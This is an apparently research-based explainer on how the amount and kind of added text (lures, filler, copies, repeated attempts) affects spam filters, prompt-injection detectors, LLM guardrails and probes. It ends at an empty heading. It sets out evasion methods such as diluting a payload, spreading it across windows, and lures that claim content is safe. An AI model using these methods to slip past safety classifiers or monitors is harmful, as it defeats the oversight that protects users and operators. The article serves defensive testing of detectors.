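# How the amount of adversarial text affects detection by machine-learning classifiers

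## What to count: payload, lures, filler, copies and attempts

Machine-learning detectors screen email for spam, scripts for malware and, more recently, the prompts and documents sent to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. These detectors are classifiers, programs that have learned from labelled examples to separate malicious inputs from harmless ones. An attacker can try to get a malicious input past a classifier by adding other text and leaving the malicious part unchanged. Spammers were padding their mail with ordinary words in the early 2000s, and Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a script whose author had inserted thousands of lines of false safety notices for AI reviewers.

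Adding more adversarial text sometimes helps the attacker and sometimes makes the attack easier to detect. The effect varies partly because of how detectors combine evidence, and partly because people who write about "more adversarial text" have counted quite different things.

Adding text to an input that a finished detector will score is evasion, while planting bad examples in a detector's training data is poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, separates the two by stage, placing poisoning at training and evasion at deployment. Older writing on spam blurs the distinction. For example, Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) covers both padded messages and corrupted filters. The same words can have opposite effects in the two cases. Words from legitimate mail can lower the score of a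 spam message that carries them, but when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues put such words into mail that a filter then learned from as spam, the scores of later legitimate mail went up.

Fooling a detector is also different from making a language model obey a harmful request. When a detector screens the model's input, a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in a document or web page to redirect the model that reads it) must do both. In *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), 41% of injections worked against one small model and 43% against another. Injections that the detectors had missed were not clearly more or less successful than those they had caught.

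### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of an attack, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

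Any test of a detector with a threshold produces four counts. Suppose a tester runs 200 malicious and 10,000 harmless inputs:

| | Malicious inputs | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the fraction of malicious inputs that the detector flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The remaining 25% is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the fraction of harmless inputs that the detector flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

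Even at that 1% false positive rate, 100 of the 250 alarms are false. In live traffic, harmless inputs usually outnumber attacks by far more than fifty to one, so operators need very low false positive rates. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) therefore compared prompt-injection detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1% in *PromptShield*. Their own detector caught 65.3% of attacks, and an earlier one, PromptGuard, caught 9.4%. A detection rate means little without its false positive rate, because a detector that flags every input catches every attack.

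A detector's threshold also determines which changes in score alter the verdict. Biswas set the thresholds of three detectors so that each would flag about 1% of harmless prompts. The resulting thresholds were 0.004, 0.021 and 0.028, all far below 0.5. At a threshold of 0.028, an attack is still flagged if added text lowers its score from 0.90 to 0.10, but a drop from 0.04 to 0.02 lets it through. A tester who records only verdicts will miss the larger drop, and one who records only average scores may misjudge the smaller one.

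### Five kinds of "more"

The payload is the harmful part of an input, which the detector is meant to find. More payload should raise the detector's score, so an attacker who adds it presumably has some reason other than evasion. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) built prompts out of labelled sentences and asked three LLMs to list the harmful ones. With prompt length fixed, the models found a larger fraction of the harmful sentences as their share of the text rose from 5% to 50%. The models were not asked to judge whole inputs, but detection at that level should benefit at least as much, since finding one harmful sentence may be enough to flag the input.

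Lures are text added to make the detector treat the input as harmless, such as words typical of legitimate mail or false claims of safety. Whether they work depends on what the detector has learned to associate with them. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that well-chosen words lowered spam scores while random dictionary words raised them. Biswas appended one short instruction to about 210 malicious inputs, telling the classifier that the content was safe. The share of attacks caught by an LLM judge fell from 29% to 19%, but the share caught by two conventional classifiers rose from 44% to 96% and from 32% to 81%. Those two had probably learned to flag instructions aimed at a model, so the lure acted as extra payload.

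Filler is text around the payload that points to neither verdict. Studies more often report dilution than no effect. Dilution is a loss of detection that occurs when added text reduces the payload's share of the input. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports a related pattern for attacks hidden in academic papers submitted to an AI reviewer. As the text around the same attack grew from the abstract to the full paper, defences that worked on short inputs let more attacks succeed.

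Filler can raise a score too. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) scores short overlapping windows of a document and keeps the highest score. A longer document has more windows, so there are more chances for a harmless window to score high by accident. At 2,000 words and a threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged every harmless document in the test. It still ranked documents with an injection above harmless ones almost perfectly, so the filler did little to hide the attacks.

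The type of filler also affects detection. Biswas surrounded the same instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent harmless document or meaningless padding. At 600 characters, one detector's average score was 0.007 with the coherent document and 0.600 with the padding. Testing only with random characters could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that added length doesn't hurt detection.

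Adding copies means repeating text that is already there, whether payload or lure. The effect depends first on whether the detector counts repeats. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains that the spam filters SpamBayes and DSPAM ignored how often a word occurred within a message, while POPFile counted every occurrence. A second copy of a lure word therefore adds weight in a filter like POPFile but not in one like SpamBayes.

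*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) compared copies with filler by testing 15 guardrails, which are detectors that screen an LLM's inputs and outputs, on inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. In one set, a harmful passage was surrounded with filtered Wikipedia text, and average detection fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. In the other, the harmful passage was repeated until it filled the whole input, and detection fell from 85.4% to 67.5%. This second drop is evidence against the simple view that more payload means a higher detection rate. Dilution cannot explain it, because those inputs contained only payload. Chen and colleagues attribute it to length itself, for instance to limits on how much text a model can take in.

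The last kind of "more" is more attempts, meaning separate inputs, and it need not change the score of any one of them. What rises is the chance that at least one gets through. If each attempt passes with probability *q*, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *N* passes is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

*LaCache* (2026) applies this formula to attacks on a cache that reuses an LLM's earlier answers for similar questions. With *q* at 0.42%, 50 attempts give a 19% chance of success, and about 164 give an even chance. Making that many attempts also makes the attacker easier to detect by monitoring for volume and duplicates. The attempts have to differ from one another, because a detector that always gives the same text the same score will reject a rejected text every time it is resubmitted.

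The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is not true when attackers learn from their failures. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the formula as a baseline, comparing the success rate that independent repeats of a first attempt would give with that of an attacker model that knows which earlier attempts failed. The same comparison is possible for one experiment in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting prompt injections on web pages, although that experiment measures whether web-browsing agents obey injected instructions, not whether a detector flags them. Against an agent running GPT-5.5, the original injections worked on 0.49% of tasks, and up to 64 attempts, revised along the way, raised this to 65%. Independent repeats would give about 27%, or less if some tasks are harder than others, so the revisions must have helped considerably. Against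 an agent running Sonnet 5, up to 64 attempts raised the rate from 2.05% to 31%, where the formula gives 73%. The early successes there probably came from a minority of easy tasks, and further attempts on the hard ones gained little. A formula based on a single average *q* can therefore underestimate or overestimate the success of repeated attempts.

Counting payload, lures, filler, copies and attempts together makes compatible results look contradictory. In the longest inputs in both of Chen and colleagues' sets, the attacker controls all 32,000 words, but the guardrails catch 25% of attacks in one set and 67.5% in the other. These results would seem to conflict if both were recorded as "32,000 words of adversarial text". Results for the single safety claim in Biswas's test also seem to conflict, even though the kind and amount of text stay the same, because the detectors differ.

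### Amount, share and length

Once testers have chosen which kind of text to count, they can report it as an amount or a share. The amount is the quantity of payload or lure, in words, tokens (the words or word fragments that language models process) or copies. The share is that amount divided by the length of the whole input.

Twenty lures of 50 words each total 1,000 words. They make up 50% of a file that is 2,000 words long, including the lures, but only 0.5% of one that is 200,000 words long. A report that gives only the number of lures therefore doesn't distinguish the two files. To reach 50% in the longer file, the attacker would need 3,980 lures to match the 199,000 words of other text.

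The payload also has an amount and a share, and adding lures changes its share. Suppose each file also contains 200 words of payload. The shorter file was 1,000 words long before the attacker added the lures, so the payload made up 20% of it, and the lures cut that to 10%. In the longer file, the payload's share was about 0.1% both before and after. The lures in the short file therefore dilute the payload as well as making the file look harmless, and a change in detection could come from either effect. In the long file, they barely dilute the payload, which was already a tiny share of the text.

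Because share is amount divided by length, changing one of the three always changes at least one other. Adding lures in place of other text, at a fixed length, raises both amount and share. Adding filler around a fixed payload raises length and lowers share. Scaling everything up in proportion raises amount and length but keeps share the same. Ghorbanpour and Fraser make this point about their own measure, the ratio of harmful text, which they say "mixes two factors", so they ran their dilution test on counts of sentences instead. Chen and colleagues report by share and find that detection in prompts drops from 73.7% where the payload is at least half the input to 31.7% where it is under 0.5%. Their inputs with low shares also tend to be long, so they rely on the set filled with copies to attribute most of the loss to dilution. Cloudflare reported the number of comments, their ratio to the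 code and the size of the file separately.

The share of adversarial text also depends on whether it is counted in messages or tokens. Nelson and colleagues described their attack on SpamBayes by the percentage of training messages the attacker controlled, and it did serious damage at 1%. But each attack message could contain most of a dictionary. At 2% of messages, the attack mail held between 6.4 and 7 times as many tokens as all the original mail, or roughly 87% of the tokens in the training set.

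## Filters that add up word evidence

Many spam filters of the early 2000s scored a message by adding up evidence from its individual words. The same arithmetic applies to any detector whose score is a sum, and a tester can use it to predict the effect of added text before running any tests.

### The log-odds sum

Naive Bayes was the most popular filter of this type. It learns from labelled mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. To score a new message, it starts from the general odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by one ratio per word: the word's probability in spam divided by its probability in legitimate mail. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if words occur independently of one another within each class. They rarely do, which is why the method is "naive". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

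log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Each word has a fixed weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags the message when the sum passes a threshold.

Suppose a word occurs in 2% of legitimate messages and 0.5% of spam. Its weight is log(0.005 / 0.02), or about −1.39 with natural logarithms. Adding the word lowers the score by 1.39 whatever else the message contains, so if a message starts 5 points above the threshold, four such words are enough to get it past the filter.

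This calculation does not use the message's length or the payload's share of it. Words with a weight of zero don't change the score, so no amount of neutral filler can dilute the payload. Because the filter assumes that words occur independently, it counts the hundredth good word as much as the first. In real mail, words from the same topic tend to occur together, so the later ones carry little new information.

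Maximum entropy filters, better known as logistic regression, also add up word weights and compare the total with a threshold, but their training sets all the weights jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

### How many words it took

Lowd and Meek measured how many added words each type of filter could withstand. They trained both types on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later messages from other users. They set each threshold so that the filter wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail, and attributed some of this high rate to users' labelling mistakes. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to fool, so an operator who needs a much lower false positive rate would probably get worse results.

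To compare the filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through.

The average negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was −0.0243, so an attacker who adds only good words of average strength needs 42 of them to reach a total weight of −1 (1 / 0.0243, rounded up). The strongest good word had a weight of −0.1329, so any list of distinct words would need at least eight. In the maximum entropy filter, the average was similar, at −0.0229, but the strongest word had a weight of −0.6346, so two words of that strength would be enough.

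Mistakes are expensive for the attacker. The average positive weight in the naive Bayes filter was 0.0449, so one average spammy word cancels nearly two average good ones. If a fifth of the added words are spammy, each word contributes on average

0.8 × (−0.0243) + 0.2 × 0.0449 ≈ −0.0105,

and the number needed rises from 42 to 96. If more than about 35% are spammy, the additions raise the score, and adding more of them makes things worse for the attacker.

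Adding random dictionary words raised the spam score on average in both filters, and about 132 of them would have doubled the median message's margin over the naive Bayes threshold. Lowd and Meek's explanation is that most email was spam by then and spam often contained random words already, so an arbitrary word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate mail.

The other ways of choosing words did lower the score. This is how many words each needed to get the median blocked message through:

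| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Score rises | Score rises |
| Common English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| Good words found with about 3,000 to 4,000 queries to the filter | 59 | 20 |
| Strong good words found with over 60,000 queries | 29 | 9 |

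The ranges come from using different collections of English text to choose the words. Lowd and Meek calculated the figures for common and rare-in-spam words from average weights, without padding actual messages. Some of the totals are larger than the number of words in the list they came from.

An attacker who chooses words well can add fewer of them. Compared with the best list of common words, the best words found by querying the filter cut the number needed by a factor of about 30 for naive Bayes and over 90 for maximum entropy. Knowing that an attack added 100 words is therefore of little use in judging its strength without knowing how the attacker chose them. For an additive filter, the total weight of the added words is a better measure, and a tester with access to the filter can compute it.

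A word list that works well against one filter may work poorly against another. Among the lists of words rare in spam, the one drawn from Reuters news was the best against naive Bayes, where it needed 112 words, and the worst against maximum entropy, where it needed 735. The list from Usenet discussion groups was the best against maximum entropy and the worst against naive Bayes. An attacker can avoid this problem by querying the target, but may not need to. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes a later attack that uses a separately trained model to find its words and worked on traditional classifiers even when the attacker knew little or nothing about the target.

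Accuracy on ordinary mail did not predict robustness either. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, yet nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it. Along with its accuracy, the filter had some very large weights, which an attacker who can query it will find. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

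### When the curve bends back

Average word weights predict the average score, but padded copies of the same message score differently, so a few may get through even when the average copy would not. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) shows how much this can matter. Wittel and Wu added between 10 and 400 random words to one very short spam message, making 1,000 versions at each length. They drew the words either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words, and tested the messages on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114.

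CRM114 flagged every version, and its median score rose as common words were added. Wittel and Wu suggest that the words formed sequences that CRM114 associated with spam. With 50 common words added, by contrast, SpamBayes rated nearly all the messages "unsure", its third verdict, and with 100 it classified 943 of the 1,000 as legitimate. Dictionary words had the same effect, but it took about four times as many. This seems to contradict Lowd and Meek, who found that random dictionary words backfired, but the two studies used different filters and training mail, and a word's weight depends on both.

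In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a thread on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, Meyer (2004) objected that Wittel and Wu's test message had almost no headers, that the spam and legitimate training mail came from different collections, and that they had removed spammy words from their list of common ones. The missing headers matter in any additive filter because evidence from headers is part of the margin that added words have to overcome.

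Meyer then reran the test with the same short message. SpamBayes again failed badly when trained on public mail like Wittel and Wu's. It did far better when trained on Meyer's own mail, and under two of the three training schemes Meyer tried, detection fell and then recovered. The table shows how many of 1,000 messages were flagged as spam, with one of those two schemes in the last column.

| Words added | Wittel and Wu, dictionary words | Wittel and Wu, common words | Meyer's own mail, common words |
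|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 | 1,000 | 847 |
| 25 | 937 | 772 | 751 |
| 50 | 484 | 16 | 706 |
| 100 | 22 | 0 | 719 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 840 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 904 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 954 |

A sum can produce a dip like this if the added words lean slightly towards spam on average but vary a lot. Say that the message starts a margin *m* above the threshold, and that each random word adds *b* on average, with a standard deviation of *s*. After *n* words the average margin has grown to *m* + *bn*, but the spread between differently padded copies has grown too, to *s*√*n*. What determines the detection rate is roughly the ratio of the two:

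(*m* + *bn*) / (*s*√*n*)

This ratio falls until *n* reaches *m* / *b* and rises afterwards. With a moderate number of words, some copies happen to draw enough good ones to get under the threshold. As more words are added, their slight average lean towards spam outweighs the chance variation between copies. For Lowd and Meek's dictionary words and their median blocked message, the ratio would be lowest at about 132 words.

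This is only a likely explanation of Meyer's numbers, because SpamBayes does not add up every word. Peters (2003), in *training problem?*, confirmed that by default it uses at most the 150 tokens whose probabilities are furthest from neutral. A message with few words of its own leaves most of those places free for padding, but beyond 150 tokens an added word counts only if it displaces another. A test of Meyer's filter at only 10 and 400 words would miss the dip and suggest that padding helps detection, while a test at only 10 and 50 words would suggest that padding hurts it.

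Padding spam with random words is a poor strategy, but it can get a few copies through. John Graham-Cumming of the POPFile project reports in Virus Bulletin that adding random words to a short spam message got 0.04% of the copies delivered.

### Repeated words

Whether repeating a word changes a naive Bayes filter's score depends on which version of naive Bayes the filter uses. McCallum and Nigam's *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification* describes two versions. The Bernoulli model records only whether each word in its vocabulary occurs in the message, so adding an absent word moves the score by a fixed amount and further copies have no effect. The multinomial model raises each word's probability to the power of its count. In logarithms the exponent becomes a multiplier, so *k* copies of a word with weight *w* contribute *kw* to the score.

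An attacker facing a presence filter needs different good words. The strongest ones run out first, and the total effect cannot exceed the sum of all the negative weights in the vocabulary. Lowd and Meek describe their filters in terms of presence, so their figures are best read as numbers of distinct words. A filter that counts copies has no such limit, so an attacker can succeed by repeating even a very weak good word enough times.

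POPFile counts every copy of a word. In Virus Bulletin, Olivier Guillion and Graham-Cumming took a spam message that POPFile had scored at 0.999829, or odds of about 5,800 to 1 in favour of spam. They added 1,000 copies of a common, almost neutral word, with a probability of 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam. Each copy shifts the log odds by log (0.464 / 0.536), or about −0.143. The original log odds were about 8.7, so 61 copies would have been enough to make the message more likely legitimate than spam by POPFile's score. The full 1,000 copies shift the log odds by −143, for a predicted spam probability of about 5.9 × 10^−59, which matches the figure POPFile displayed.

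The attacker still has to guess a word that the filter counts as evidence of legitimate mail, but has a good chance of guessing right. In the mail of several long-time POPFile users, 50% to 80% of the most common English words that POPFile did not already ignore counted as evidence of legitimate mail.

Wittel and Wu also compared word lists with and without repeats and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence about repetition, because their random draws contained few repeats. Meyer says the common-word list had 10,000 words, and 400 random draws from a list that long would include only about eight repeats.

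Filters counted repeated copies of a word because doing so made them more accurate on ordinary text. McCallum and Nigam found that the counting model made 27% fewer errors on average across several topic-classification datasets. Schneider, in *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Anti-Spam E-Mail Filtering*, also found gains on two collections of email. The best counting filter raised accuracy from 98.00% to 98.86% on one and from 95.91% to 97.45% on the other, roughly 40% fewer errors on each. As a defence, Guillion and Graham-Cumming propose capping the number of copies that count, which could keep most of this benefit, since a word's first few occurrences presumably carry most of the information. They also suggest ignoring common or nearly neutral words.

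### Retraining

Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective defense against good words. In their test, the attacker added up to 100 words to each message, one at a time, and stopped as soon as the message got through. Depending on the word list, this got 63% or 87% of previously blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and over 99% past the maximum entropy filter. They then retrained both filters with 5,000 newer messages in which the spam contained good words, duplicating these messages to give them extra weight. The retrained filters blocked about the same share of padded spam as the original filters had blocked of unpadded spam.

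Retraining a filter on enough spam that contains a good word changes the sign of the word's weight. The word becomes evidence of spam, so adding more of it helps the filter. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, found that after they put 30 good words into half of the spam in the training set, good words in later spam began to make detection more likely. They caution that this works only if later attacks use the same words as the spam in the training set. Lowd and Meek likewise assume that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists of good words.

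Retraining on padded spam can also make a filter misclassify legitimate mail, and the problem is worse when the filter counts every copy of a word. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent POPFile three spam messages, each padded with 1,000 copies of a different common word, and then corrected its classifications as a user would. After this retraining, POPFile reclassified a short, friendly email containing the three words as spam, with a probability of 0.9998.

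### Splitting the message

Jorgensen and colleagues tried to remove the weakness without relying on padded examples in training. Their method, multiple-instance learning, splits a message into parts, scores each part separately and treats the message as spam if at least one part is spam. If the parts have spam probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the message's probability is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

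If a message has a spammy part that scores 0.95 and a block of good words that scores 0.01, the formula gives 0.9505. Adding more good words might lower the block's score to 0.0001, but the message would still score 0.95. A filter that added the log odds of the two parts would give the original message about 0.16, and more good words would lower that further. The formula behaves much like taking the maximum, which many neural detectors do.

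They tested it on 36,674 messages, always training on one period and testing on the next, and added as many as 500 random good words to half of the spam. The table gives recall at the threshold where 90% of flagged messages were spam.

| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-instance, words sorted by type | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Multiple-instance, message cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
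| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

These figures understate the attack's effect because half of the spam was unpadded. If the filters still caught the unpadded half at their original rates, naive Bayes caught about 2% of the padded messages, logistic regression about 15%, and the filter that sorted words by type about 89%.

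Only about a tenth of the 500 added words were among the 500 features that the filters used. The rest had no effect on the score, so the damage came from roughly 50 words.

Robustness depends mostly on how the message is split. The most robust version sorts words into spammy, neutral and legitimate groups by their frequencies in the training mail, which keeps added good words separate from the spammy ones. Cutting the message in half works only while the added words stay in one half. With this method, recall held up fairly well to about 50 added words, then fell as the good words began to outweigh the spammy ones in both halves. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the 500 words through the message instead of appending them, recall dropped from 0.673 to 0.506, little better than naive Bayes.

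Sorting by type somewhat reduces accuracy when there is no attack. That version had the lowest score of the seven filters on a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks spam above legitimate mail, at 0.946 against 0.981 for logistic regression. When a well-informed attacker put all the good words it used in every spam message, the filter's recall fell to 0.743 and about a quarter of the messages it flagged were legitimate. Logistic regression's recall in the same test was 0.057, but Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

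Another of their tests shows how an experiment can miss the effect of padding. They attacked a filter that compares how well a message compresses under models of spam and of legitimate mail. The filter at first seemed fairly robust on unprocessed messages, but by default it read only the first 2,500 bytes, and the good words were at the end. When they let it read 5,000 bytes, recall with 500 added words was 0.702, and at 10,000 bytes it was 0.627. A tester should check that the added text reaches the part of the detector that computes the score.

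### Removing the negative weights

A more drastic defence is to forbid negative weights, so that no word can count in a message's favour. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) train such a classifier in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. It flags an input when its harm score reaches a fixed threshold, and adding text cannot lower that score. In their spam test, the success rate of attacks that add words fell to 0%. The attacker has to remove or disguise the payload instead.

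A filter that counts only spammy words cannot use signs of legitimacy, and Jorgensen and colleagues' results suggest that this can greatly weaken detection. They trained a logistic regression filter on spammy words alone. Adding good words to spam had no effect on it, but its recall never rose above 0.723, even when no good words had been added. Such a filter also has difficulty with long harmless messages, because nothing in them can offset the mildly suspicious words they happen to contain.

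Good-word attacks have outlasted the filters they first worked against. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reports that research on attacking spam filters has mostly concentrated on good-word attacks. It also describes one study in which adding a single word significantly reduced a naive Bayes filter's accuracy.

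## Neural detectors that pool over long inputs

Many neural detectors compute a score for each token, or for each window (a short stretch of the input), and then combine the scores using some kind of average. Neutral filler alone can therefore hide a payload from these detectors, though it has no effect on a filter that adds up word weights. The rule for combining the scores, called pooling, largely determines how detection changes as the input grows.

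Much of the evidence on pooling comes from probes, which are small classifiers that run on a language model's activations (the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text). Because probes are simple, researchers can change the pooling rule while keeping almost everything else the same.

### Ways to combine the scores

Some detectors discard part of the input before scoring it. If a detector reads only the first *L* tokens, a payload after that point does not affect its score, so the payload's position matters more than its amount. A payload placed at random in 100,000 tokens has about an 8% chance of falling within the first 8,000. Testers truncate inputs too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, but cut the data to at most 20,000 tokens, so its results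 do not cover longer inputs.

Mean pooling averages the *k* token or window scores:

score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) / *k*

If harmless windows score 0 on average and payload windows score 4, an input with a payload share of *p* scores 4*p* on average, so adding filler lowers the score. Length also matters, because chance differences between windows average out more in longer inputs.

Attention-weighted pooling is also an average, but the detector learns to give some tokens more weight than others:

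score = Σ *a*ⱼ*s*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ = exp(*q*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*q*ᵢ)

Here *q*ⱼ is a learned relevance score for token *j*, and the weights *a*ⱼ add up to 1. What matters is the payload's share of the weight. If each payload token gets *r* times the weight of a harmless one, then *m* payload tokens among *k* get this fraction of the total:

*rm* / (*rm* + *k* − *m*)

With *r* at 20, a single payload token gets 17% of the weight among 100 tokens but only 0.2% among 10,000. Attention therefore delays dilution but does not prevent it. For that token to keep half the weight, its relevance score must exceed the others' scores by 4.6 among 100 tokens and by 9.2 among 10,000.

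Other detectors, including many built from LLMs, have no separate pooling step. They classify the input from the model's state at the last token, so the model's attention does the pooling. Chen and colleagues found that, in six guardrails, the last token's attention to a harmful passage shrank as more harmless text surrounded it, but not when copies of the passage filled the input.

Maximum pooling keeps only the highest score:

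score = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ)

If a detector uses the maximum score across all windows of text, adding filler cannot lower that score, though it may raise it by chance. Detection depends on how far the highest-scoring payload window exceeds the maximum score that harmless text of the same length tends to produce.

Rolling-window pooling averages the scores within every stretch of *w* neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest average:

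score = maxₜ (*s*ₜ₋*w*₊₁ + … + *s*ₜ) / *w*

Detection depends on the largest share of any one window that the payload fills, rather than its share of the whole input. Cunningham and colleagues averaged scores over a 16-token window when training their probe, because otherwise one token with an extremely high score could get a whole harmless conversation flagged. In use, they replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which gives older tokens steadily less weight and needs only one stored number. Their monitor counts an attack as stopped if the score crosses the threshold at any point while the model is responding. Any monitor that acts on the first crossing effectively takes the maximum score over time, even if it averages scores first.

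### A model worked by hand

A simple model shows how much the choice between mean and maximum pooling can matter. Suppose that window scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that their mean is 0 for harmless windows and 4 for payload windows. For each input length, the tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of harmless inputs.

With a single window, the threshold is 2.33, which a standard normal variable exceeds 1% of the time. A payload window scores 4 on average, 1.67 standard deviations above the threshold, so the detector catches it about 95% of the time.

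Now put that payload window among 99 harmless ones. The mean of 100 harmless scores has a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1, so the threshold for the mean is 0.233. The payload raises the average only from 0 to 0.04, and the detector catches about 3% of such inputs. In general, *m* payload windows among *k* raise the mean by 4*m*/*k*, while its standard deviation is 1/√*k*. The separation between malicious and harmless inputs, in standard deviations, is therefore

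(4*m*/*k*) / (1/√*k*) = 4*m*/√*k*.

If the detector takes the maximum score, keeping the false alarm rate at 1% across all 100 harmless windows means each window can exceed the threshold with a probability of only about 0.0001. This requires a threshold of 3.72. The payload window's score still averages 4, so the detector catches about 61% of inputs that contain a payload.

| Payload windows | All windows | Payload share | Caught by the mean | Caught by the maximum |
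|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 14% | 82% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 3% | 61% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 40% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 14% | 99% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Neither the amount nor the share alone is enough to predict these detection rates. Detection can range from 95% to almost zero for one payload window, and also for a 1% share under mean pooling. Mean pooling catches one payload window in ten exactly as often as ten in 1,000, because *m*/√*k* is the same, even though the amount and the share each differ by a factor of ten. Readers can compare such cases if a tester reports both the amount and the total length.

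The maximum does better than the mean in every row with filler because the payload windows are distinctive. If the evidence is instead weak and widespread, with 30 of 100 windows averaging 1, the mean catches 75% of inputs and the maximum only about 10%, because hardly any single window stands out.

Spreading a strong payload thinly has a similar effect on windowed detectors. If each payload token scores one standard deviation above harmless text, a window of 16 such tokens scores four standard deviations above a harmless window, like the payload window in the model. If those 16 tokens are spread across 16 windows, each window's score rises by only a quarter of a standard deviation. The maximum over 100 windows then catches about 1.3% of inputs, down from 61%, while the overall mean still catches 3%. In practice, a payload must stay coherent enough to do harm, which limits how thinly an attacker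 can spread it.

### The square-root law

The ratio *m*/√*k* also appears in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking files such as photographs. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) sets out a square-root law, which says that the amount of information someone can hide safely grows only with the square root of the space available. A picture with four times as many pixels can safely hold about twice as much hidden data.

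In the simplest version, the picture has *n* independent pixels, each 0 or 1, and hiding a message of size *m* slightly changes the probability of a 1 in the pixels it uses. A detector can count the ones. The message shifts the expected count in proportion to *m*, while the count varies by chance in proportion to √*n*. The best possible detector therefore becomes almost perfectly accurate if *m*/√*n* grows without limit, and close to guessing if *m*/√*n* shrinks towards zero.

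In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) tested three hiding methods against four detection methods on real images, varying the sizes of the message and image, and found close agreement with the law. Ker concludes that researchers should be wary of describing hidden messages by their rate, which is the same as the payload's share.

The law limits every detector, yet in the worked model the maximum did far better than the mean, because a payload window with an average score of 4 is strong evidence by itself, while changing one pixel leaves hardly any. The maximum's threshold still rises with length, so it too would eventually miss a lone payload window, but the decline is slow, and it still catches 23% at 10,000 windows. Both fields also have an exception. A hidden message that leaves the file's statistics unchanged is undetectable at any size,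 and a payload whose windows score just like harmless text would be equally undetectable by all of these pooling rules.

Both the law and the worked model assume that the parts of a text are independent, which isn't true of real text. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the proof to files in which each element depends on its neighbour, and Ker conjectured that the law holds whenever such dependence fades quickly with distance. But a document's topic affects all of its windows, however far apart they are, so a harmless security manual, for instance, might score a little high throughout.

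Suppose that a tenth of the variance in window scores comes from a component that all the windows of an input share. Averaging cannot remove this component, however long the input is, and the separation for the mean becomes

(4*m*/*k*) / √(0.1 + 0.9/*k*).

For long inputs, this depends almost entirely on the share *m*/*k*. At a 1% share, the mean now detects about 1.4% of inputs at both 1,000 and 10,000 windows, compared with 14% and 95% under the independent model. More payload at a constant share may therefore help much less in real documents than the square-root law suggests.

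### Gemini prompts of a million tokens

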